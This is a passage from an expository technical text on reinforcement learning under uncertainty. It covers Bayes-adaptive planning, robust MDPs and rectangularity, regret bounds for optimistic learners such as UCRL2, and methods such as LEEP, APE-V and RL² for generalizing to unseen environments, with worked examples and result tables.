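The gaps are widest in the larger problems. BEB nearly matched BAMCP on the loops, but only with a bonus tuned to that problem, while BAMCP used the same settings throughout. Guez and colleagues also ran BAMCP on an infinite grid, where each row and column has an unknown parameter that affects the rewards in all its cells. BAMCP earned less when they gave it a wrong prior, which swapped the row and column parameters.

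Simulation is slow to identify the better of two nearly equal choices. In a test with γ = 0.95, one option gave a certain reward of 0.5 and the other gave a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. After 16 successes and 18 failures from a uniform prior, the uncertain option has an expected reward of 0.472 but a Gittins index of 0.5044, so the agent should choose it. BAMCP needs very many simulations to detect such a small advantage.

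### Rewarding uncertainty directly

A cheaper approximation plans with the average model and changes the rewards so that the agent explores. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, give a recent version. For each state and action, their method computes how uncertain the agent still is about the rewards and transitions, and divides this by the largest possible uncertainty to get a weight u between 0 and 1. It then replaces the expected reward with

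(1 − u) × (expected reward) + u × (uncertainty)

and solves the average model with these rewards. After each step the agent updates its belief and repeats the calculation. Older methods add a bonus to the estimated reward, so an early estimate that is badly wrong still influences the agent. Here that estimate counts for little while u is high.

The method depends on a scaling factor η that multiplies the uncertainty. In the two-option problem, the standard deviation of B's payment is 0.5, so its uncertainty is 0.5η. Before the agent has tried B, u is 1 for B, and the modified reward is 0.5η. A's payment is certain, so its reward remains 0.6. The agent therefore tries B and behaves optimally here if η is above 1.2. Otherwise it never tries B, like an agent that uses the average model unchanged.

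Ma and Lee compared methods over 1,000 steps on two standard problems. On a five-state chain with random slips, EUBRL earned 3,473 on average and the plain average model earned 3,078. Two older bonus methods earned 3,465 and 3,462, too close to EUBRL to distinguish given the spread between runs. On a problem with two loops, EUBRL earned 395 and the average model earned 233. EUBRL's lead over other methods grew on larger problems with rare rewards. In a grid where only the far corner pays well and random rewards elsewhere distract the agent, a version of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior succeeded in every run.

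The comparison also included posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, which draws one MDP from the belief and acts as if it were the true one. It earned 3,158 on the chain and 377 on the loops. In the two-option problem, an agent that makes a new draw at every step tries B with probability 0.5 each time until it has seen B's reward. It earns 7.5 on average, compared with 7.7 for the optimal policy. Posterior sampling doesn't depend on how much time is left, so an agent that hadn't yet tried B would still try it with probability 0.5 on the last step, when it could no longer use what it learned.

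Ma and Lee prove that, for a broad class of priors, EUBRL's losses while learning come close to the lowest that any method can guarantee. They also prove that it can fail with a bad prior. In their two-option example, the prior is confidently wrong, so the agent has little uncertainty, gets little reward for exploring, and will very likely keep choosing the worse option indefinitely.

### Settling on the worse option

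Even an optimal agent with a correct prior can settle permanently on the worse option. The owner who gives up on the machine after four failed repairs may have a sound one, because a sound machine wears out immediately after each of four repairs in a row with probability 1/16. The owner then runs it worn forever, for a return of 40 instead of 54.5. Giving up is still the right decision given what the owner knows, because another repair has an expected return below 40. The owner learns nothing from running a worn machine, so neither the belief nor the decision changes after that.

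Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied this possibility for a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product and can choose from a finite set of prices. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe his question as whether a seller who follows an optimal policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually. Rothschild showed that the seller generally is not. Economists call this incomplete learning.

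In a test that Guez and colleagues ran, the agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and an uncertain option. At γ = 0.95 and with a uniform prior, their index calculations imply that the agent should pull the uncertain option again after one failure, although its expected reward has dropped to 1/3. After two failures and no successes, the agent should take the sure 0.5 forever. If the uncertain option succeeds 60% of the time, the chance that it fails on both of its first two pulls is 16%. The agent also gives up if failures outnumber successes by two at any later point in the first ten pulls, so the chance that it abandons the better option within those ten pulls is about 34%. For an option that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance is about 1.2%.

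*On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) proves that if the options in a discounted bandit are certain to have different average payoffs, any optimal policy stops experimenting after finitely many pulls and keeps to one option. Any finite number of pulls can be misleading, so that option may not be the best. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended Rothschild's result to more general discounted bandits.

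The result depends on discounting, which limits how much the agent can gain from what it learns. According to the survey of two-armed bandits, Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the index rule leads to complete learning. A patient agent also makes fewer mistakes. With γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, the machine's owner should keep trying until eleven repairs in a row have failed immediately, which happens to a sound machine only once in 2,048 cases. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves a general version for bandits with finitely many possible payoffs. Under a condition on the prior, as γ approaches 1, the optimal agent's average payoff approaches that of an agent that knows the best option, uniformly over all possible success rates.

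An agent can also stop learning while it is still trying to earn as much as it can. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, each customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which formula is true. Suppose the seller always sets the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. If the seller's probability for the second formula is 2/3, the average chance of a sale is 1 − 0.5p, and the best price is 1. Both formulas give a 50% chance of a sale at that price, so the customer's decision provides no evidence about which is true. The seller keeps charging 1 and earns an average of 0.5 per customer, although the best price would earn 0.544 under the first formula or 0.533 under the second.

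This seller looks only one customer ahead, but McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller who discounts the future and plans optimally can also have prices that converge to an uninformative one. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller learns the truth exponentially fast by avoiding prices at which the two formulas predict nearly the same chance of a sale. They also prove that, for two modified versions of the one-customer rule, the expected total loss relative to a seller who knew the demand from the start stays below a fixed amount however many customers arrive.

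## Unknown environments without a prior

An agent may know which MDPs are possible without having any probabilities for them. It then has no single expected return to maximise, because a policy's expected return depends on the MDP. Researchers mostly compare policies either by their lowest expected return over the possible MDPs or by their regret, the reward they lose compared with an agent that knew the MDP from the start.

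### The best worst case

A robust MDP replaces the known transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. The agent looks for the policy whose worst-case expected return over this set is highest. The set often comes from data, for example all transition probabilities close to the frequencies in past records.

In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent starts in a state with two actions, A and B. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0. Both states lead back to the start. The right action never changes, but the agent doesn't know which it is. Rewards are possible only every second period, so at γ = 0.9 an agent that knew the right action would get a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 4.74.

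A stationary agent chooses A with the same probability x on every visit. It succeeds with probability x if A is right and 1 − x if B is right, so x = 0.5 gives the best worst-case return, about 2.37. Letting x vary with time doesn't help, because on any visit a Markov policy's chances of success in the two MDPs add up to 1. Its two returns therefore add up to 4.74, and at least one of them is at most 2.37.

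An agent with memory can toss a coin on the first visit, see where the action leads, and choose the right action from then on. Its expected return is 0.45 from the first visit plus 3.84 from all later ones, or about 4.29 in both MDPs. No policy can guarantee more, because none can beat a coin toss in the worst case on the first visit. The agent needs one bit of memory to record which action is right.

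The occupancy proof fails because the stationary policy that matches the agent with memory depends on the MDP. The matching policy chooses A about 90% of the time if A is right and about 10% if B is right, so no single stationary policy matches the agent in both MDPs.

The agent can eventually stop using its memory with little loss, because discounting makes late rewards negligible. If it chooses A on every visit after the thirtieth, its guarantee falls by less than 0.01. Grand-Clément shows that every discounted robust MDP has a near-optimal policy that eventually becomes stationary, though the switch comes later as the allowed loss shrinks.

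### Rectangularity

Finding the best guarantee is NP-hard in general, even with only two possible MDPs. For some larger sets of MDPs, computing the worst case of a given deterministic stationary policy is also NP-hard.

Part of the difficulty is that the same unknown quantity can affect payoffs in several states. Suppose an agent makes one decision, in either a left state or a right state, and an unknown p lies between 0 and 1. On the left, its best action pays 1 − p on average. On the right, it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 2p − 1 on average. If the agent starts on the right and wants the best worst-case average, it should take the sure 0, because the gamble might be worth −1. But if it is equally likely to start in either state, taking the sure 0 on the right guarantees an average of only 0, while tossing a fair coin between the two options there guarantees 0.25. The risks partly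 cancel because a low p reduces the gamble's payoff but raises the payoff on the left. No single policy is therefore optimal for both ways of starting.

Rectangularity rules out such links. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the transition probabilities out of each state can vary independently of those out of other states. It is sa-rectangular if they can also vary independently for each action within a state.

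With an s-rectangular set, the agent can again work state by state, using a robust version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over π(s) of min over P of Σ π(s, a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here π(s) gives the probabilities of the actions in s, and the minimum runs over the possible transition probabilities out of s. The right-hand side is still a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution.

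If the set is also closed and convex (convex means that it contains every mixture of its members), some stationary policy is optimal among all policies. Grand-Clément proves this by finding a stationary policy π\* and a possible MDP M\* such that π\* is optimal in M\* and M\* is the worst case for π\*. Since M\* is an ordinary known MDP, no history-dependent policy does better in it than π\*. Every other policy therefore has a worst case no better than π\*'s.

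The original example has no such M\*. The best policy for each of its two MDPs always chooses one action, and that policy does worst in the other MDP. The set is s-rectangular, since the agent is uncertain about only one state, but it isn't convex. The table shows how the guarantee changes as the set grows.

| Possible MDPs | Best guarantee | A policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| One action always succeeds and the other always fails | 4.29 | Toss a coin once, then choose the right action |
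| A succeeds with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, for any p from 0 to 1 | 2.37 | Toss a coin on every visit |
| Each action's chance of success can be anything | 0 | Any policy |

The set in the second row includes p = 0.5, where both actions succeed half the time. Every policy gets 2.37 there, so memory can't raise the guarantee. The third row is sa-rectangular and includes an MDP in which both actions always fail.

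An optimal policy may need to randomise with an s-rectangular set, but not with an sa-rectangular one. In the second row, a p that is bad for A is good for B, so mixing the two actions protects the agent. With an sa-rectangular set, each action has its own worst case, which doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it, so mixing can't beat the action with the highest worst-case value. This holds even if the set isn't convex.

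Rectangularity can make an agent too cautious. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), a paper on planning by simulation, notes that enlarging an uncertainty set to make it rectangular can only lower the guarantee. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, write that the uncertainty in many real problems isn't rectangular. For example, a patient's genetic background can affect the outcomes of many treatments at once, so evidence about one treatment is evidence about the others. A rectangular set ignores that connection, so the agent loses some of the opportunity to learn.

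Rectangularity is usually defended on the grounds that it makes the problem solvable, and Grand-Clément shows that a much weaker condition would not be enough. If the robust Bellman equation gives the right guarantee for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution, then the convex hull of the uncertainty set must be s-rectangular. When there are at least two states and two actions, s-rectangular sets are also the only closed convex sets that always allow a policy that is optimal from every start.

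### Environments that change over time

So far the transition probabilities have been unknown but fixed. If they can change from period to period, learning may be useless. Suppose the right action in the example can change before every visit. An agent that has just succeeded with A then has no reason to expect A to succeed again, and the best guarantee falls from 4.29 to 2.37, which the agent can achieve by tossing a coin on every visit.

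Grand-Clément treats the worst case as chosen by an adversary and distinguishes three versions by what the adversary sees before choosing each period's probabilities. If it sees the current state, with or without the agent's action, every closed uncertainty set has an optimal stationary policy. The adversary can then choose different members of the set in different states, so only the set's rectangular enlargement matters.

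If the adversary has to choose before it sees the state, a stationary policy is still enough for s-rectangular sets, but not always for others. In one example, the agent is equally likely to start on square A, where it must guess which of two actions earns a reward of 1, or on square B, from which it may reach A one period later. Each period, the adversary picks one of two sets of transition probabilities. The first set rewards the first action on A and leaves an agent on B with nothing. The second rewards the second action on A and lets an agent on B move to A. With γ = 0.5, the agent should choose the first action on A with probability 5/8 in the first period and 1/2 in the next. This guarantees an expected discounted reward of 0.3125, while the best stationary policy guarantees only 0.3.

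### From worst cases to regret

A worst-case agent can also choose not to learn when learning risks only a small loss. For example, suppose the worn machine is either sound or defective, but this time the owner has no probability for either. Never repairing guarantees 40 at γ = 0.9. Repairing once, and giving up if the machine wears out immediately, is worth 48.6 if the machine is sound but 39.4 if it is defective, so a worst-case owner never repairs. Rectangularity doesn't cause this, because only one state-action pair is uncertain.

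Regret is how much less the owner gets than an owner who knew the machine's condition would get. If the machine is sound, that owner would get 54.5, so never repairing has a regret of 14.5, while the trial repair has a regret of 5.9. If the machine is defective, the trial repair has a regret of 0.6.

Most work on regret uses undiscounted rewards. If g is the best long-run average reward in the true MDP, the regret after T periods is

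gT − (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1))

A learner has sublinear regret if its expected regret divided by T tends to zero, so that its average reward approaches g.

A policy that ignores history can't achieve this unless it happens to be good in every possible MDP. In the example with actions A and B, the best average reward is 0.5 per period. After 1,000 periods, a Markov policy has an expected regret of at least 250 in one of the two MDPs, while the agent that remembers the first outcome has an expected regret of 0.5. A policy with low regret in both must end up choosing A in one and B in the other, and since it starts out the same in both, only its observations can lead it to choose differently.

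Even history doesn't help if a mistake is permanent. Wang and Si give a version in which the good and bad states last forever. The agent chooses once, without any information, so every policy has expected regret of at least about T/2 in one of the MDPs. Sublinear regret is possible under weak communication, which requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it will eventually leave for good whatever it does.

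### Learning by optimism

Many learning algorithms rely on optimism, which means acting as if the best plausible MDP were the true one. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey, describes the UCRL algorithm as the foundation of this approach. Its best-known version, UCRL2, by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, repeats four steps:

1. Use all past observations to estimate the average reward and the transition probabilities of each action in each state.
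2. Collect all MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities lie within a margin of these estimates. After n tries of an action in a state, the margin is roughly proportional to 1/√n.
3. Find the MDP in this collection with the highest achievable average reward, and a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal in it.
4. Follow this policy until the number of tries of some action in some state has doubled, then return to step 1.

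The collection in step 2 is an sa-rectangular uncertainty set, which makes step 3 feasible. UCRL2 plans for the best MDP in the set, whereas a robust agent would plan for the worst.

Suppose A has succeeded in 60 of 100 tries and B in 1 of 4, and the margin after n tries is 1.5/√n. A's success probability could plausibly be as high as 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, and B's as high as 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so the agent tries B. If B has succeeded in 10 of 25 tries by the next update, its upper limit is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the agent goes back to A. The agent loses nothing if its optimistic guess is right, and otherwise it gets data that correct the guess.

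This also explains how fast regret grows. Each try adds at most about the current margin to the regret, and the sum of 1/√n over the first N tries is about 2√N. With S states and A actions, T tries spread over SA pairs therefore add at most about 2√(SAT). Unknown transitions add two factors. The margin for a whole distribution over S next states is larger by about √S, and ending up in the wrong state can add regret in proportion to the time it takes to get back. The diameter D measures this time as the expected number of periods the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. For the machine, D is 2, the average time a good machine takes to wear out. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 is therefore at most about DS√(AT), apart from constants and logarithms.

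### How much regret is unavoidable

No learner can avoid regret that grows as √T in the worst case. If two actions differ in success probability by ε, a learner needs about 1/ε² tries to tell them apart. With T periods it can't reliably detect a difference of 1/√T, and choosing the worse action throughout would give a regret of T × 1/√T = √T. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) quotes a result of Jaksch and colleagues that every learner has regret of at least about √(DSAT) in some MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D.

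With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and a million periods, the upper bound is about 630,000 and the lower bound about 45,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces UCRL3, which narrows the margins and replaces the diameter with a local version, because a state with few possible successors is easier to learn about.

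Later work replaced the diameter with the span, the most that starting in a better state can add to the long-run total reward. For the machine, the span is 8, which the gap between a good and a worn machine approached in the fixed-horizon table. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the span is 8/12, or about 0.67, well below the diameter of 2. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound of √(span × SAT), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier algorithm had matched the bound, but nobody knew how to run it efficiently.

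When the task restarts every H steps, the corresponding lower bound is √(H²SAT), and several recent algorithms match it, according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether learners can also match the lower bound when they draw a random MDP from their current belief instead of choosing the most optimistic one.

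The √T bounds describe the hardest MDP for each T. In any fixed MDP, UCRL2's regret eventually grows only as log T. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies how small the factor multiplying log T can be. UCRL2's factor grows as the best and second-best policies get closer in average reward, because the learner then needs more data to tell them apart.

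### Matching an agent that knew the environment

Sublinear regret has an older counterpart in adaptive control, the study of controllers that learn about the system they control. Kurano (1972), in *Discrete-Time Markovian Decision Processes with an Unknown Parameter*, considers a finite process whose transition probabilities depend on an unknown parameter with finitely many possible values. The agent starts with any action. In each later period, it finds the parameter value that makes its observations most likely and takes the action that would be optimal if that value were correct. Kurano proves that the agent's long-run average reward equals that of an agent that knew the parameter.

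The proof shows that the chance of a wrong estimate after n observations is at most a constant times λⁿ, for some λ below 1. Suppose there are two possible values, and every action leads to one of two states, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under one value and 0.2 and 0.8 under the other. Then the chance of a wrong estimate is at most 0.8ⁿ. Summing this bound over n ≥ 1 gives 4, so the agent has a wrong estimate in at most four periods on average, however long the process runs. The resulting total loss is finite, so the average loss per period goes to zero as the number of periods grows.

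Kurano's strict conditions require every action in every state to provide evidence about the parameter, which excludes a seller who settles on a price at which both demand formulas predict the same sales. They also require every stationary policy to have a long-run average that doesn't depend on the starting state, which excludes permanent mistakes.

Wang and Si prove that any policy with sublinear regret in every MDP of an uncertainty set also has the best worst-case average reward, whether or not the set is rectangular. Such a policy achieves the highest possible average reward in each MDP. Its worst case is therefore the lowest of these optimal averages, and no policy can do better in the MDP where that lowest value occurs. In the example with actions A and B, the agent with memory is guaranteed an average of 0.5, and the agent that tosses a coin on every visit gets 0.25.

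An agent that keeps exploring can achieve the guaranteed average reward even as its total reward over T steps falls further behind T times that average, typically by an amount that grows as √T. Wang and Si construct a policy whose expected shortfall stays below a fixed amount. It follows a stationary policy that is optimal in the worst-case MDP and continually tests whether its observations fit that MDP. If they don't, it switches to a learning algorithm until the end of the current stage. Later stages are longer and use stricter tests, so false alarms become rare.

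### The learning rule and the policy it recommends

A learner's actions depend on history, but the policy it eventually recommends does not have to. After one trial, the agent with memory in the A and B example can recommend "always choose A" or "always choose B", either of which is deterministic and stationary. UCRL2 also follows a stationary policy within each round of its four steps, and uses history only to decide when to change policy and which policy to follow next.

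Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, study a learner that is judged only on the policy it recommends after exploring. It explores in episodes of H steps, each starting from the same state, and the recommended policy must be optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner's rules for exploring and stopping depend on the data it has gathered, but the recommended policy needs only the current state and step, because the true MDP has an optimal policy of that kind.

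In each episode, Kone and Jamieson's algorithm computes the best policy for its estimated MDP. It then draws MDPs from a widened posterior distribution until it finds one in which that policy isn't optimal. The algorithm uses this MDP to identify what is still uncertain, and explores where new data would best reduce that uncertainty. The posterior serves only to guide exploration, so the algorithm's guarantee doesn't depend on a correct prior.

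They also prove that a learner needs at least about log(1/(2.4δ))/Γ episodes on average, where Γ measures how much evidence the best exploration policy gathers per episode against the alternative MDP that is hardest to rule out. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% only about doubles this number. Their algorithm reaches the bound as δ tends to zero, assuming the true MDP has a single optimal policy.

Kone and Jamieson cite earlier research, which found that a learner with low regret can't be the fastest at identifying the best policy in every MDP. Keeping regret low means rarely trying actions that look bad, but a learner may have to try them often to be sure that they are bad. An earlier method compares all deterministic Markov policies, which is impractical even for small problems. With five states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2⁵⁰ such policies, or about 10¹⁵. The computation per episode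 in Kone and Jamieson's algorithm grows only as S²AH, which is 500 here.

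## Agents tested in environments they were not trained in

The learner in Kone and Jamieson's setting can recommend a policy that ignores history because it will use the policy in the same MDP it explored. But engineers train many policies, usually neural networks, in a limited set of environments and then use them in new ones.

An agent can do badly in a new environment even when it observes the full state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must find the otters in a zoo, using a hand-drawn map that shows where they are. After practising in a few zoos, the robot reads all their maps correctly, and following the map is the best policy in each of them. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. Looking through the windows of the enclosures works 95% of the time in any zoo, so a robot that misreads more than 5% of new maps should do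 that instead. It won't learn this in the training zoos, where following the map always works.

### Guessing what a picture shows

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. The agent sees a picture and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent has to guess again about the same picture. The episode ends after a correct guess or after 20 guesses. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures using DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, then tested it on new ones.

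In this task, an agent guesses the category of a picture and can guess again if it is wrong. The picture determines the category, so the task is a fully observed MDP, and the optimal policy is to guess correctly the first time. The agent learned to do this for the training pictures, but when it misread a new picture, it repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. Two variants did just as well on the training pictures and better on new ones. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the categories in order from most to least likely.

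Suppose that after training, the agent is 80% sure a picture shows a shirt and 20% sure it shows a coat. The table gives the expected number of wrong guesses.

| Policy | If it's a shirt | If it's a coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guess "shirt" with probability 2/3 every time | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

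The third row shows the best an agent can do without memory. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, without discounting, such an agent should guess each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. With chances of 0.8 and 0.2, it should guess the more likely category twice as often as the other. An ordinary image classifier has the same uncertainty but gets only one guess, so it should choose "shirt".

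### The epistemic POMDP

The training environments rule out some MDPs but leave many others possible. Given a prior, Bayes' rule assigns a probability to each remaining MDP. Ghosh and colleagues define an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" refers to uncertainty from a lack of knowledge), in which each episode takes place in one of these MDPs, drawn at random, and the agent doesn't know which.

If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The best policy at test time is therefore an optimal policy for the POMDP, and such a policy generally uses history. The POMDP is again a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and its starting belief is the agent's belief at the end of training. The agent has less time here to benefit from exploring, because only one test episode counts.

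In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a related result that needs no prior. If two environments look the same at some point but require incompatible actions there, any policy that is close to optimal in both must, on average, reach that point with different memory contents in each. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier proofs that, for some families of MDPs, an agent can't find the best policy for each MDP without practising in the new environment, but a few practice episodes are enough.

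An agent needs no memory if one policy is optimal in every MDP that remains possible. A policy that is optimal in nearly all of them isn't enough. Suppose an agent can stay, which gives a reward of 0, or switch, which gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the possible MDPs and −200 in the rest. Always switching is optimal with probability 99%, but it averages −1.01 per step, twice the average loss from choosing by coin toss.

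The best memoryless policy can consist of actions that are never optimal. In another example from the paper, two MDPs are equally likely. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first MDP and −2 in the second, another gives −2 in the first and 1 in the second, and staying gives 0 in both. A memoryless agent should always stay, although staying is suboptimal in both MDPs. An agent with memory can try one of the risky actions, observe its reward, and take the better action from then on. At γ = 0.9, its expected return is −0.5 + 9 = 8.5.

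An agent should randomise only where it is uncertain, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere, as many training methods do, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a prize lies at the far left or the far right of the bottom row of a tree with ten forks on the way down, and an agent that misses it starts again from the top. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first fork and then keeps going in the same direction, so it finds the prize on half its descents. If it also took a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, it would find the prize on only about 19% of them.

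### LEEP and the Procgen games

Ghosh and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, so that their disagreements indicate what the training levels leave uncertain. A combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If all four choose left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. If some choose left with probability 0.9 and the others choose right with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses each with probability 0.5. During training, each policy maximises its reward minus a penalty for differing from the combined policy. LEEP has no memory, so it aims only for the best memoryless policy.

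The LEEP experiments used four games from Procgen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates at random. The agent saw the screen as a 64 × 64 image, trained on 200 levels and then played new ones. The baseline was PPO, a standard training algorithm, with a bonus for random behaviour. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below the untrained network's score, while LEEP's did not. Averaging the four policies' probabilities instead of taking the highest gave worse results, as did leaving out the penalty.

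Later tests were less favourable. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on all 16 Procgen games after 25 million training steps. LEEP did better than PPO on three games and worse on the other 13. The table shows average scores on new levels, including those of the paper's own method, ExpGen.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
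| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

LEEP also did badly on the training levels of StarPilot (5.3, against 29.0 for PPO) and Miner (1.9, against 11.3). Its main problem was learning these games at all, perhaps because it divides its practice among four policies. These scores therefore don't count against the argument about uncertainty, but they do show that acting on uncertainty can make learning harder.

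ExpGen replaces LEEP's random moves with deliberate exploration. It trains ten memoryless policies for reward and, separately, a policy with memory that is trained to visit as many different places as possible. When enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it follows the exploring policy for a few steps, until it reaches a place where the ten may agree. The method works because exploration carries over to new levels much better than reward-seeking does. After training on 200 mazes, the exploring policy scored only 1.7% lower on new mazes, while a policy trained for reward scored 38.8% lower.

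### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't practise any further. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that this puts the agent in the same position as one trained on a limited set of levels, because many MDPs fit the records but differ elsewhere.

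Most offline methods respond with conservatism, penalising actions that are rare in the data. One of the paper's examples is a driver whose records cover the main roads well but barely cover a shorter side street. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and the side street is equally likely to take 20 minutes if clear or 60 if blocked. A conservative driver takes the main road. A driver who tries the side street and turns back if it is blocked, losing 5 minutes, needs 27.5 minutes on average.

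Being cautious can also leave an agent stuck. In another example, an agent must leave a room with four doors, three of them locked, and a picture shows which one is open. An agent that misreads the picture and ignores history will keep trying the same locked door forever.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that some optimal policy for this problem depends only on the state and on how the agent's belief has changed since training. Their algorithm, APE-V, approximates the belief with a set of value functions, each representing one hypothesis about the environment and starting with equal weight. After each step, the agent multiplies each function's weight by e^(−error²), where the error is how far the reward and new state differ from that function's prediction, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With two functions, one exactly right and the other off by 1, the weights move from 0.5 each to about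 0.73 and 0.27. The policy takes the state and these weights as input, and it trains on many different weightings so that it can respond to any of them.

APE-V was better than the alternatives at escaping from the room, and often succeeded even when only one of its value functions classified the picture correctly. It also tended to try nearby doors first, which reduces walking. In an offline version of Procgen's Maze with 1,000 training mazes, it solved 79% of new mazes, compared with 75% for a conservative method. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%.

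APE-V gained little on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for controlling simulated robots. It scored 90.3 on one walking task, where SAC-N, a conservative method, scored 87.9. On a hopping task it scored lower than SAC-N, 98.5 against 101.8. Ghosh and colleagues think these datasets are rarely consistent with several distinct hypotheses about the environment, in which case there is little to adapt to.

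### Learning to explore with RL²

APE-V updates its belief with a hand-designed rule. The earlier *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) instead trains a recurrent network, which learns what information to carry in its internal state from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward, and a flag that indicates whether the episode has ended.

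In each training trial, the network acts for several episodes in a new MDP drawn from a chosen distribution. It keeps its internal state between episodes and loses it when the trial ends. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward of a whole trial. After training, the weights can stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new MDP through its internal state alone.

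In the earlier ten-step choice, option A is a sure reward and option B either always or never gives a reward. If B is good in half the training trials, a network that tries B once and remembers the result averages 7.7 per trial, compared with 6 for always choosing A. Training therefore favours weights that produce this behaviour, even though nobody gives the network a prior, Bayes' rule or a reward for exploring.

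In general, training maximises

average over MDPs M from the training distribution of E[ return in M ]

over the policies that the network can represent, and these can use history. This is the objective of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, with the training distribution as the prior. A network that maximised it perfectly would therefore be Bayes-optimal for that distribution. In practice, the network may be too small, or the training algorithm may stop at a worse policy.

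Duan and colleagues compared RL² with human-designed algorithms and gave the Bayesian ones the true prior. The random MDPs in their tests had ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps.

| Problem | RL² | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 options, 100 pulls | 83.5 | 82.8 (Gittins index, approximated) |
| 50 options, 500 pulls | 438.9 | 463.7 (Gittins index, approximated) |
| Random MDPs, 10 episodes | 156.2 | 150.2 (BEB) |
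| Random MDPs, 100 episodes | 1,913.7 | 1,973.9 (optimistic posterior sampling) |

RL² did best when time was short, probably because it learned to stop exploring sooner than algorithms designed for long runs. It fell behind on the longer problems. In the case with 50 options, the same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate that index, so the training algorithm was what had failed to find the better policy.

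RL² also trained on finding a target in a maze from a first-person view, with two episodes per maze. In new mazes of the same size, it took an average of 52.4 steps in the first successful episode and 39.1 in the second, so it had retained some information about where the target was. It sometimes lost this information and searched again.

### Outside the training distribution

The performance of a Bayes-optimal policy depends on its prior, which the designer sets here by choosing the training environments. If B were good in only 10% of the training trials, the best policy would never try it. A network that learned this policy would earn 6 instead of 7.7 in an environment where B is good half the time.

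Environments that never occur in training are a harder problem. Suppose B pays 1 on 70% of pulls. A network trained only on options that always pay or never pay will return to A permanently if its first pull of B fails, which happens 30% of the time. If the first pull succeeds and the second fails, that result has probability zero under every MDP in its training distribution. Bayes' rule then gives no answer, and the network's behavior depends on incidental details of its training.

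Moderate changes to the environment can be harmless. Duan and colleagues trained their agent in mazes of 5 × 5 cells and tested it in mazes of 9 × 9, where it still found the target in about 97% of episodes. The second episode was at least as short as the first in 71% of the large mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones. In third, fourth and fifth episodes, which it had never had in training, the agent performed about as well as before but did not improve.

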